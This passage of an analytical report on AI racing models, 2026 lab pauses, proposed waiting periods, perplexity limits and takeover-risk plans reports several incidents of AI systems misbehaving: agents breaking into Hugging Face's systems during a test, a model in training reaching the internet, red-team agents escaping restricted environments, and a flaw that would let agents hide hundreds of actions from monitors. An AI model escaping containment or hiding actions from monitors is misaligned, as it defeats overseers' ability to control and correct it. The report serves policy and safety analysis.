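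| Part of a racing laboratory's requirement | Cumulative hazard per month |
|---|---|
| Profits arrive later | 0.0025 |
| The laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.005 |
| A delay lowers its chance of winning the market | 0.075 |

The last figure is by far the largest and the least certain. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of market competition to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong competition must be to explain such a race, but nobody has measured how strong it is.

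If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. This openness is nearly the opposite of the secrecy Larsen and colleagues recommended. But it relies on complete and instant publication, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals who would read the same findings.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

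Real developers can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm is above it, a disaster may occur that permanently ends both firms' profits.

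Firms that have reached the threshold can pace by advancing at speed g, so that they never cross it. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both race, profits grow at α − β. If both pace, they grow at only g(α − β). Pacing therefore gives up (1 − g)(α − β) of growth in return for avoiding the hazard, and it is the better outcome for both firms if

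λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here λ is the effective hazard. If the hazard changes as firms move away from the threshold, λ is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much to them as the changing one does.

When λ is below this level, pacing cannot last. A firm that starts racing will be ahead of its rival or level with it, so its profits and its danger will be no worse than if both had raced. The firm therefore gets at least the value of a joint race, which is more than it gets from pacing.

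A firm whose rival will race regardless has less reason to hold back. It loses β from the rival's progress either way, so it gives up (1 − g)α by slowing down, all the extra growth from its own capability. It slows down only if λ is higher than (1 − g)α. These two cutoffs create three regions.

| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing, depending on what the firms expect |
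| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The firms discount future profits at a rate r = 3. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is a decade, profits grow by 10 per cent a year in a joint race and by 5 per cent under pacing, and the hazard of racing is 9 per cent a year.

The value of pacing together is

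1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)) = 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4

which is four years' worth of current profits. The value of racing together is

1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 ÷ 2.9 = 0.345

or about three and a half years' worth. Both firms prefer to pace. But suppose one has a small lead and knows that the other will never slow down. If it paces until the other catches up and then races, it gets 0.340. If it races at once, it gets 0.345, so it races.

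The condition for pacing may be hard to meet in an industry that grows as fast as AI. Suppose profits grow at a rate of 1 a year if firms race and 0.5 if they pace. Firms that cared only about profit would agree to pace only if the hazard were at least 0.5 a year, which means a 39 per cent chance of disaster in the first year. As Fudenberg and Koh say, pacing is easier to sustain if firms also care about what a disaster does to everyone else. Executives presumably care about their own survival too, though perhaps not enough to give up that much growth.

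The model also gives a reason to seek agreement early. Firms already far above the threshold would have to pause for a long time before safety caught up, and they would be in danger throughout. In the model they then keep racing, even when they would have paced had they started at the threshold.

### Hidden models

Companies can use a new model internally before they release it, so a rival may not know how far ahead they are. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between building a model and deploying it. Each firm paces as long as the other appears to, and races forever once it sees the other racing. But a firm can race undetected for the length of the lag and gain a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can't close that lead because both firms are then at top speed.

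This is more tempting when the lag is longer. The table applies their formula to the example above, assuming a constant hazard whenever a deployed model is over the threshold.

| Hazard of racing, per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10 months |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any length |

Secrecy undermines pacing most when firms only slightly prefer it. Placing outside evaluators inside each company, as Amodei proposes, would shorten the detection lag. Cutting that lag from a year to a month would make pacing possible at a hazard of 5.5 per cent but would make no difference at 9 per cent.

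This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge about capabilities increases the danger. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and can't react, so learning that a rival is close can only lead them to take more risks. Firms that compete repeatedly can use the same knowledge to detect cheating. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite another model in which revealing capabilities usually lowers risk, except in a very hostile race that a team can almost certainly win by cutting corners. Developers are making repeated choices now, so openness about capabilities probably helps unless they think the race is about to end.

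### Whether safety research makes pacing easier

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes pacing easier. Suppose the hazard in the example is only 4 per cent a year. At g = 0.5, pacing requires a hazard of at least 5 per cent, so the firms race. If research raises g to 0.7, pacing is possible above 3 per cent and is the only outcome that can last above 6 per cent, so the firms could now pace. At g = 0.9, these cutoffs fall to 1 and 2 per cent, so only pacing can last.

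Research and coordination are complements here, so more of one makes the other more valuable. A campaign for an agreement would fail at g = 0.5 whatever its budget, but could succeed at 0.7. But even at 0.7, the firms may still race if each expects the other to, so a funder might do more good by paying for inspections than for even faster research. The best division of money depends on which region the firms are in.

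Racing can also remain an equilibrium however fast safety research progresses. This can happen if the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises steadily with distance above it. As g approaches the top speed, a racing firm pulls away from the threshold more slowly, so it gains less by racing but also runs less risk. With the same α, β and r as before, racing is an equilibrium at every g if each unit of distance (how far a firm advances in a decade of racing) adds no more than 0.4 a year to the hazard. If each unit adds no more than 0.2, pacing can't last at any g. But if the hazard jumps to a fixed level at the threshold, fast enough safety research rules out racing.

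Another kind of safety research makes models above the threshold less dangerous without moving the threshold. This can make pacing harder. If such research halves the hazard in the example from 9 to 4.5 per cent a year at g = 0.5, two firms that could have paced at no risk will race. Their chance of disaster over a decade is about 36 per cent, compared with about 59 per cent if they had raced at the old hazard.

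Gan's model has a milder version of the same effect. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the laboratories kept to their old speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the laboratories respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk.

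Gan's figures also suggest that research and coordination are partly substitutes. Doubling the productivity of safety research removes 31 percentage points of risk when laboratories race, but only about two under a common rule, because the rule has already removed nearly all the risk. Safety research is therefore most valuable if coordination fails, and someone who thinks agreement is unlikely could reasonably put nearly all their effort into research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, the same person should first ask whether the research would make agreement likely.

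Jensen and colleagues study what happens when computing power gets cheaper. Developers in their model use it for both safety and performance, and better performance can make safety harder to achieve. Doubling the computing power for both purposes multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by

2^(a − θb)

where a and b measure how fast safety and performance improve with computing power, and θ is how strongly better performance undermines safety. Suppose a and b are both 0.5. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve by 19 per cent. If θ is 1.5, they worsen by 16 per cent. Cheaper computing reduces safety only if θ is greater than a/b, and nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier models. (Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on many sets of numbers by computer and did not prove them.)

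They also warn that a modest subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often increases the risk, in some cases because the rival cuts corners to keep up. A very large subsidy makes the race safe, since the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, are more hopeful about rewards. In several of their scenarios, rewarding developers that follow safety measures speeds up development while keeping it safe. Those rewards depend on safe behaviour, unlike a general discount on chips.

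### What the models leave out

Fudenberg and Koh treat g, the speed of safety research, as fixed, whatever the firms do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would divert time and resources from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. If so, g falls when firms race and recovers when they pace, and the model would understate both the danger of a race and the value of getting out of one.

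They also give both firms the same constant top speed. Rodriguez warned that if AI systems take over AI research, a firm that pauses for a month may fall several months behind. Slowing down would then put a firm at a greater disadvantage, and a short period of secret racing would produce a much larger lead.

Fudenberg and Koh ask what profit-seeking firms would do without a government to punish cheating, so their model can't show how well enforceable rules would work. Han and colleagues do study punishments. According to Jensen and colleagues, Han's team found that a tax on unsafe development lowers the risk under certain conditions but can hold back innovation too much. The Han model leaves out competition between countries, which might tempt a government to regulate too little. Fudenberg and Koh think their own results might apply to the United States and China, but states have aims other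 than profit and can threaten each other in ways that companies can't.

The model also assumes that firms agree about the danger, but real developers disagree. Suppose one firm in the example puts the hazard of racing at 9 per cent a year and the other puts it at 3. The second firm races whatever it expects the first to do. The first would need a hazard of 10 per cent to slow down alone, so it races too. Evidence that raised the second firm's estimate to 6 per cent would make pacing possible, even if it didn't make any AI system safer.

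## Ways of slowing competitors and what they have achieved

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their own work, and company heads and legislators proposed ways to slow the whole industry. The two companies' pauses are the best evidence so far of the benefits and drawbacks of restraint, although most of what outsiders know about the pauses comes from the companies themselves.

### Companies that slowed themselves

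In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Business Standard gives two reasons: OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls critical.

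The second pause followed the September incident in which a model in training got onto the internet. It lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then patched the flaws and tightened its network security. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that a lot of web software uses, so the work also protected people outside OpenAI.

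That is good progress for 11 days, but it was mostly security work. Such work makes it harder for a misbehaving model to escape, but doesn't make the model less likely to try. In Gan's terms, it lowers the hazard of waiting more than the hazard still ahead. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research also found several weaknesses in a pilot review that OpenAI had not found itself, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

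A pause also lasts only as long as the company wants. Rodriguez says that after the August pause, the people testing Astra told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

Anthropic's delay is longer, and the company seems to be spending more of it on alignment. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and will wait longer if its safety work is not good enough by then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic is reviewing its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks, and has started to require restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, mainly from teams that build and run the models, and more than 100 others will follow.

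The staff transfers could matter more than the delay. In a field of 600 safety researchers with k = 0.5, another 100 people working for three years produce as much extra research as a three-month delay for everyone. That is about twice what the field would gain from six weeks, and it would gain six weeks only if every rival waited too. The 100 also stop doing capability research. (This assumes that they all go into alignment and are as good at it as the people already there. Some of them will work on security.)

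Some critics doubt that the delay was a sacrifice. One, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), accuses Anthropic of missing its schedule by six weeks and calling that restraint. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, also reports that Anthropic disclosed the postponement in October, before selling shares to the public, and described it as protection against theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That disclosure fits both Amodei's account and the critic's, and outsiders can't see the original schedule.

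Companies can also finish a model and hold it back. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, then released a model of the same class to the public in June. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by holding back the Mythos models. But a withheld model can still help its developer build the next one, so withholding it slows sales and misuse more than research.

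OpenAI and Anthropic have both made their formal promises depend on what rivals do. OpenAI did so in 2025 with its clause about careless competitors, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause unilaterally. Fortune (2026) reported that by June Anthropic favoured a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms. Such conditions are realistic, but they mean that a single careless company can release all the others from their promises. To their credit, both companies slowed down later in the year without such an agreement, though only for weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI complains that slowing down put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did so without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

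### What a waiting period costs

Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model help build its successors, but exempts safety and security work. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Freedom Bunker objects that 90 days is a large part of a few months' lead.

The wait would use up less of a lead than that, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model makes capability research v times as fast as the old one did. A wait of D days then costs

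D × (1 − 1/v)

days of progress at the new speed.

| Speed with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old speed | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

So developers give up little by following the rule while each model adds little to research, and they give up the most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is the situation Amodei is worried about. That is sensible for a speed limit. It also means that Anthropic gives up almost nothing at present by following its own two-week version, which shouldn't count as much of a sacrifice.

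None of this comes close to undoing the recent acceleration. According to Freedom Bunker, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the speedup came from AI doing AI research. A company working twice as fast would have to stop work for half of every year to return to its old pace. A six-week halt each year would slow it only to about 1.8 times that pace.

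In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a much stricter rule, under which the laboratory with the best model would not use it for frontier research at all and everyone else would have access to it (quoted in Willison, 2026). Howard thought that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, but a rival could use the best model to build a better one. The rule would narrow the gap between companies, which was at least half of his point. He was objecting to Anthropic keeping its strongest model for its own research, and he doesn't want to slow self-improvement.

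### What companies have agreed to do together

Amodei's September essay links its title phrase to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and proposes a three-step plan. First, companies would let in permanent outside evaluators. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. He modeled the evaluators on bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

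Amodei hopes that responsible practices will spread because companies compete for talent. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The commitment on evaluators did spread quickly. Altman promised to match it soon after the September essay, and later that month a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps. President Trump and six technology companies signed the accord, but it is voluntary, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026).

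A company gives up much less by letting evaluators in than by slowing down, though, so this is weak evidence that rivals would copy a delay. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. thezvi says Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second place. If so, influencing rivals is a poor reason to stay in front, because being in front speeds up the field.

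According to thezvi, neither company has given its evaluators everything it promised. The evaluators are useful, but they don't have full employee-like access, because even a company with nothing to hide about safety has trade secrets. METR's November estimate had the same problem, since Anthropic reportedly redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

How much this matters depends on the promise. An evaluator can tell fairly easily whether a company has started a large training run, because the run occupies many chips for weeks. To check a 14-day wait, the evaluator needs records of which model the capability researchers are using. Checking that a company has spent the time well is much harder. Thezvi similarly worries that a careless company could write mandatory risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much. He points out that Anthropic already keeps a safety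 framework for California's law alongside the one it actually works by.

### A common measure of progress

Companies that agree to stop at a certain level of capability need a way to measure it. Limits on computing power miss improvements in method, which is why OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another measure in November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for tracking how well a model predicts text it has never seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word or piece of a word (a token) that actually comes next, its average error over N tokens is

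L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

This is the logarithm of the model's perplexity, and lower is better. OpenAI published some of its own scores, which The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026) and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) summarise. The third column converts each score to the typical probability the model assigned to the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

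| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What appeared at about that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Pachocki expects major new abilities but doesn't know which |

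Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score they won't exceed until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. They would then agree on the next limit. This may be urgent because he thinks AI-driven research could bring rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that safety research probably won't keep up.

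A limit of this kind slows the leader first. Suppose one company reaches it in March and another in June, and the monitoring milestone is met in December. Safety researchers gain nine months with the leader's models held at that level, but the leader loses its three-month lead. If a third company that never signed reaches the limit in August, it passes both. OpenAI therefore deserves some credit for being willing to propose this, and for publishing scores that help competitors judge its position.

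The measure has serious weaknesses, several of which Pachocki lists. Developers train and test on different data. A model that reasons for longer before it answers becomes more capable without predicting text any better, so a company could stop at the limit and still make its systems more powerful. OpenAI's scores come from its own internal code, so nobody else can check them. A neutral body could avoid this last problem by testing every model on the same secret text, but it would have to measure the error per character because companies divide text into tokens differently.

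A METR employee quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) was unsure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than computing power alone. That seems about right. Neither Pachocki's post nor the press coverage reported any other developer agreeing to the measure.

On 30 November OpenAI went further with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Altman and his co-author Greg Brockman want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each threshold. InfoCom notes that they leave open who would enforce this and what governments would do. The earlier voluntary promises were weakest on these same points.

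### Governments

Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants to slow down. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump answered the September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China replied that the call to slow down came from a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to protect an American monopoly.

In September the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the reporting channel. It could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't slow anyone. Four days before the announcement, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for a more ambitious step, international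 standards with common measurements and incident reporting, with the United States in the lead.

An agreement to slow down would need inspection, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes as extremely complex. It warns that self-improving systems may rewrite themselves into something no human can read, and may shorten the time between innovations from months to seconds. The second claim looks exaggerated as long as training takes weeks on physical chips. Inspectors can tell that a data centre is idle without reading a model. Rules about what a model may do are harder to check, because inspectors would have to understand the model.

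American law may change sooner than relations with China. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation has largely stalled and that Republicans have mostly followed Trump in opposing it. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders want a bill, though the White House may resist.

Besides the waiting period and the evaluators, Amodei's outline would require independent testing, as well as a risk assessment before a company starts training a frontier model or uses one internally. The authorities could block training or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk or lacked security to match its capability. Such a law would slow all the American frontier companies at once, which no company can do on its own.

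### Chips, stolen models and the lead over China

Restrictions on chips slow China alone. Their effect on time depends on how fast everybody's computing power is growing. If a rival has 1/R of the leader's supply, and supplies grow G-fold each year, the rival trails by

log R ÷ log G

years. With a quarter of the leader's chips and fourfold growth, that is one year. If the rival finds a method that needs half the computing power, and the leader doesn't have it, the lag falls to six months. DeepSeek did something of this sort in early 2025. Distillation can shorten the lag too.

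Estimates of how far China lags behind the US vary. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. thezvi thinks the lead is larger, at least when judged by whether China could push the frontier forward by itself. Freedom Bunker also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose developer published its weights on 4 November, scored only 0.6 points below Astra on one index, about two months after Astra came out. A single index is a poor guide to the whole lead, and American companies reportedly have much stronger models that they haven't released. But anyone can download the published weights, so no export control can take that level of capability back.

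It is hard to say how much of the lag comes from the controls, because nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done without them. A lag of six to 12 months could reflect a large effect or a small one. Amodei wants to maintain export controls while negotiating with China about safety, and backs three bills on the subject. The Global Times complained of "technological barriers" in its response to his essay, so the controls probably make the negotiation harder. That doesn't show that they make China race, since China has commercial and military reasons to build advanced AI whatever the United States sells it.

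A longer lead over China would also add little time for safety research at present, because a leader waits only as long as it is willing to. Anthropic has been willing to wait about six weeks, and a six-month lead is already four times that long. Other American companies are a tighter constraint because they are only a few months behind. Anyone who wants more time for safety research should therefore probably care more about a rule that binds those companies than about another six months over China, unless the longer lead would persuade Congress to accept a longer wait.

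The same figures are relevant to the fear that slowing down would let China win the race. If a legal waiting period set American companies back 15 days per model, they could build a dozen models before losing a six-month lead, but only two if it set them back 72 days. The objection is therefore weak now, but it would become strong if AI systems came to do most of the research, unless China had also agreed to wait. Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and Thezvi agrees.

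Protecting model weights also preserves a lead. Suppose a company is nine months ahead and has a one-in-three chance of a theft that would wipe out the whole lead. Its expected lead is six months. If it pauses for six weeks to improve security and halves the chance of theft, its lead without a theft falls to 7.6 months, but its expected lead rises to 6.3. In this invented example, the pause benefits even a company that cares only about winning. This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic spent their time on security first, and why they could do it without an agreement. Security also helps safety, since a thief is unlikely to be more careful than the developer.

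### Threats of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states may deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence. If one state tried, its rivals would sabotage the project, and since every state knows this, none would try. The idea resembles nuclear deterrence, but the threat is to disable an AI project rather than destroy cities.

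Threatening to attack rival AI projects would slow whichever state was closest to superintelligence, for as long as the others could carry out the threat. But deterrence requires states to be able to tell when a rival has gone too far. Governments can count missiles, but a research advance inside a company may leave no outward sign, so a state might strike too late or attack a project that was no danger. The target might also retaliate. If AI development speeds up as much as its developers expect, states would have less time to find out what a rival was doing and decide how to respond.

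Defenders can reply that states may attempt sabotage anyway once they are frightened enough, so it would be better to settle the rules in advance. This approach is untested. Even if it worked, states might spend the time gained hiding and fortifying their projects, leaving little for alignment.

### Whether slowing down protects the leaders

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts Amodei's request that everyone slow down, partly because Anthropic, the company Amodei heads, was winning the race when he made it. Karpf also points out that the company was preparing to sell shares at the time. But he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. He objects to letting the industry police itself, so his criticism is an argument for government rules.

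Others also object to the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that large companies with many lawyers will write the regulations and use them to keep newcomers out. He also asks who would control the officials with the power to shut down a model. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said that laboratories should police themselves without needing anyone's permission or a cartel. Some academics doubt the danger itself. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology called recursive self-improvement a "hype train", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

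Amodei's proposal partly addresses this. It covers only companies at or near the frontier. The waiting period applies to models much more capable than their predecessors, so it would slow the leaders more than a company catching up. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. A company mainly seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for those things. But a very large company would barely notice the cost of audits and evaluators, while a new competitor would. The outline also lacks a good answer to Le Pogam's question about the officials. A right of appeal and published reasons for each decision would help.

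The objection that voluntary restraint can't last has the most evidence behind it. The longest delay so far lasted weeks. Anthropic released a new model ten days after the September essay and two more in November, and it told investors that a continuous, overlapping series of releases was essential to staying at the frontier. One of its managers said the company had called for "pacing, not pausing". Since 19 November it has had public shareholders, who may be less patient about delays. Amodei doesn't dispute the main point, and says nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

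Voluntary pauses may still be worthwhile while Congress decides. They have shown that companies can stop a training run, fix a problem and resume without obviously ruining their business, which makes a law requiring such pauses easier to defend.

### The means compared

The table covers the period up to the start of December 2026. "Time gained" means time during which somebody actually held back.

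| Means | Who slows down | Time gained so far | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI | 14 days, then 11 days; longer for its largest run | Ground lost to rivals | OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic | At least six weeks once complete | Part of a lead of a few months | Anthropic's own account |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | At most 14 days per model | Small while new models add little to research | A new trial with no results |
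| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | American frontier companies | None | 10 to 72 days of progress per model in the example | Calculation only |
| Embedded evaluators | Nobody directly | None | Exposure of trade secrets | Useful findings, but incomplete access |
| Limits based on perplexity | Companies that sign, starting with the leader | None | The leader may lose its lead | OpenAI's internal scores |
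| US–China incident channel | Nobody | None | Little | Too new to judge |
| Chip controls | China | Unknown | Harder negotiations | A lag of perhaps two to 12 months, with unknown causes |
| Protection of model weights | Rivals who would otherwise steal a model | Unknown | Weeks of staff time and training | Tests that found real weaknesses |
| Threatened sabotage | The state closest to superintelligence | None known | Risk of escalation | Theory only |

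## Planning for different amounts of political will

The companies that slowed down in 2026 did so for weeks. Safety researchers might eventually get years, or no extra time at all, depending on how much companies and governments will give up to avoid an AI takeover. This affects which work is worth doing now. For example, a company that has three months can't use a ten-year research programme, and a draft treaty won't help if no government wants one.

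### Five plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, described five situations in descending order of political will. Some of them lead to a handoff, the point at which humans let AI systems run further AI development and the accompanying safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | Work that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
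| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive safety research while AI advances slowly |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Alignment work for a quick and possibly makeshift handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Getting safety research out of AI models with little computing power, and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
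| E | Almost nobody | None | Building political will |

Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent in Plan A and 75 per cent in Plan E. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that by July 2026 he put it at about 20 per cent in Plan C and 45 per cent in Plan D. He also thought Plan D was the most likely, with a 28 per cent chance. These are one person's judgements, and there is no record of past cases to check them against.

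Someone who wants to lower the overall risk can try to move the world to a better plan or make a bad plan less dangerous. If plan i has probability pᵢ and takeover risk rᵢ, the overall risk is

Σ pᵢ × rᵢ

Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan C lowers this total by a hundredth of the difference between their risks. Reducing the risk under Plan D by one percentage point lowers the total by one point multiplied by the probability of Plan D.

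Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, is more pessimistic than Greenblatt. He puts the takeover risk at 28 per cent in Plan A, 60 per cent in Plan C and 75 per cent in Plan D. He puts the chance of Plan D itself at 25 per cent. The table shows the fall in overall risk, in percentage points, calculated from each person's figures.

| Change | Greenblatt's figures | Lifland's figures |
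|---|---|---|
| One point of probability moves from D to C | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| One point of probability moves from D to A | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| One point of probability moves from C to A | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Takeover risk within D falls by one point | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Getting a company to use its lead for safety work achieves about two-thirds as much as getting governments to agree on a slowdown by Greenblatt's figures, and less than a third as much by Lifland's. It is presumably much easier. In 2025 Greenblatt wanted most effort to go into Plans C and D, and stressed the role of AI companies' staff and leaders.

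Research that helps in a bad situation also does well in this comparison. If it cut the takeover risk in Plan D by a tenth, from 45 to 40.5 per cent, the overall risk would fall by about 1.3 points. A campaign for an international deal would have to move 3.3 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A to achieve the same reduction. Lifland, Greenblatt and three colleagues put the chance of Plan A at between 3 and 15 per cent, so at the low end the campaign would have to roughly double that chance.

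These calculations are less reliable than they look. Greenblatt's 7 per cent for Plan A dates from 2025, and the project's 2026 estimate of takeover risk under that plan was 19 to 30 per cent. If his own estimate rose to 19 per cent, his numbers would imply that moving probability from Plan C to Plan A would barely reduce the risk. That seems implausible given that he supports Plan A, so his figures probably assume different versions of the plans from the project's. A campaign that only just succeeds may also get a weak version of the plan it wanted, which would reduce risk less.

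### A deal between the United States and China

In July 2026 Greenblatt, Lifland and four others published a detailed version of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors recommend this plan but don't expect it to happen. The lead author, Thomas Larsen, also co-wrote the 2022 post on buying time.

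In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the new president proposes a joint slowdown to China. China accepts, partly because it is behind and an enforced tie is better for it than losing (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026).

The two governments don't trust each other, so they start with what they can count. Owners of large data centres declare their chip purchases, and chipmakers declare their sales. The declarations first cover companies that have bought chips equivalent to more than 10,000 Nvidia H100s, worth about $100 million, and later extend to much smaller owners. Each side sends inspectors to the other's data centres. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of the computing power used for AI. In the meantime, new training runs stop, but people can keep using existing models.

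Research restarts in 2030. Developers have to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private. Kokotajlo, who runs the project, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that this would improve safety research and help others spot dangerous practices. It would also let other companies and countries catch up, so that no single company or president controls the strongest AI.

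Capability then rises under a shared limit until 2035, when AI systems match top human experts in every field. It stays at that level for about five years. Models this capable could do alignment research themselves, and they would be similar enough to today's models that current alignment methods might mostly still work. In 2040 governments gradually relax the limit, once they have good reason to trust the systems.

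Compared with Lifland's picture of Plan D, safety researchers get an enormous amount of extra effort.

| | Plan D | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | About 1 year | About 6 years |
| Work by safety researchers | 200 person-years | 1 million person-years |
| Computing power for safety (a year's use of one H100) | 500,000 | 100 billion |

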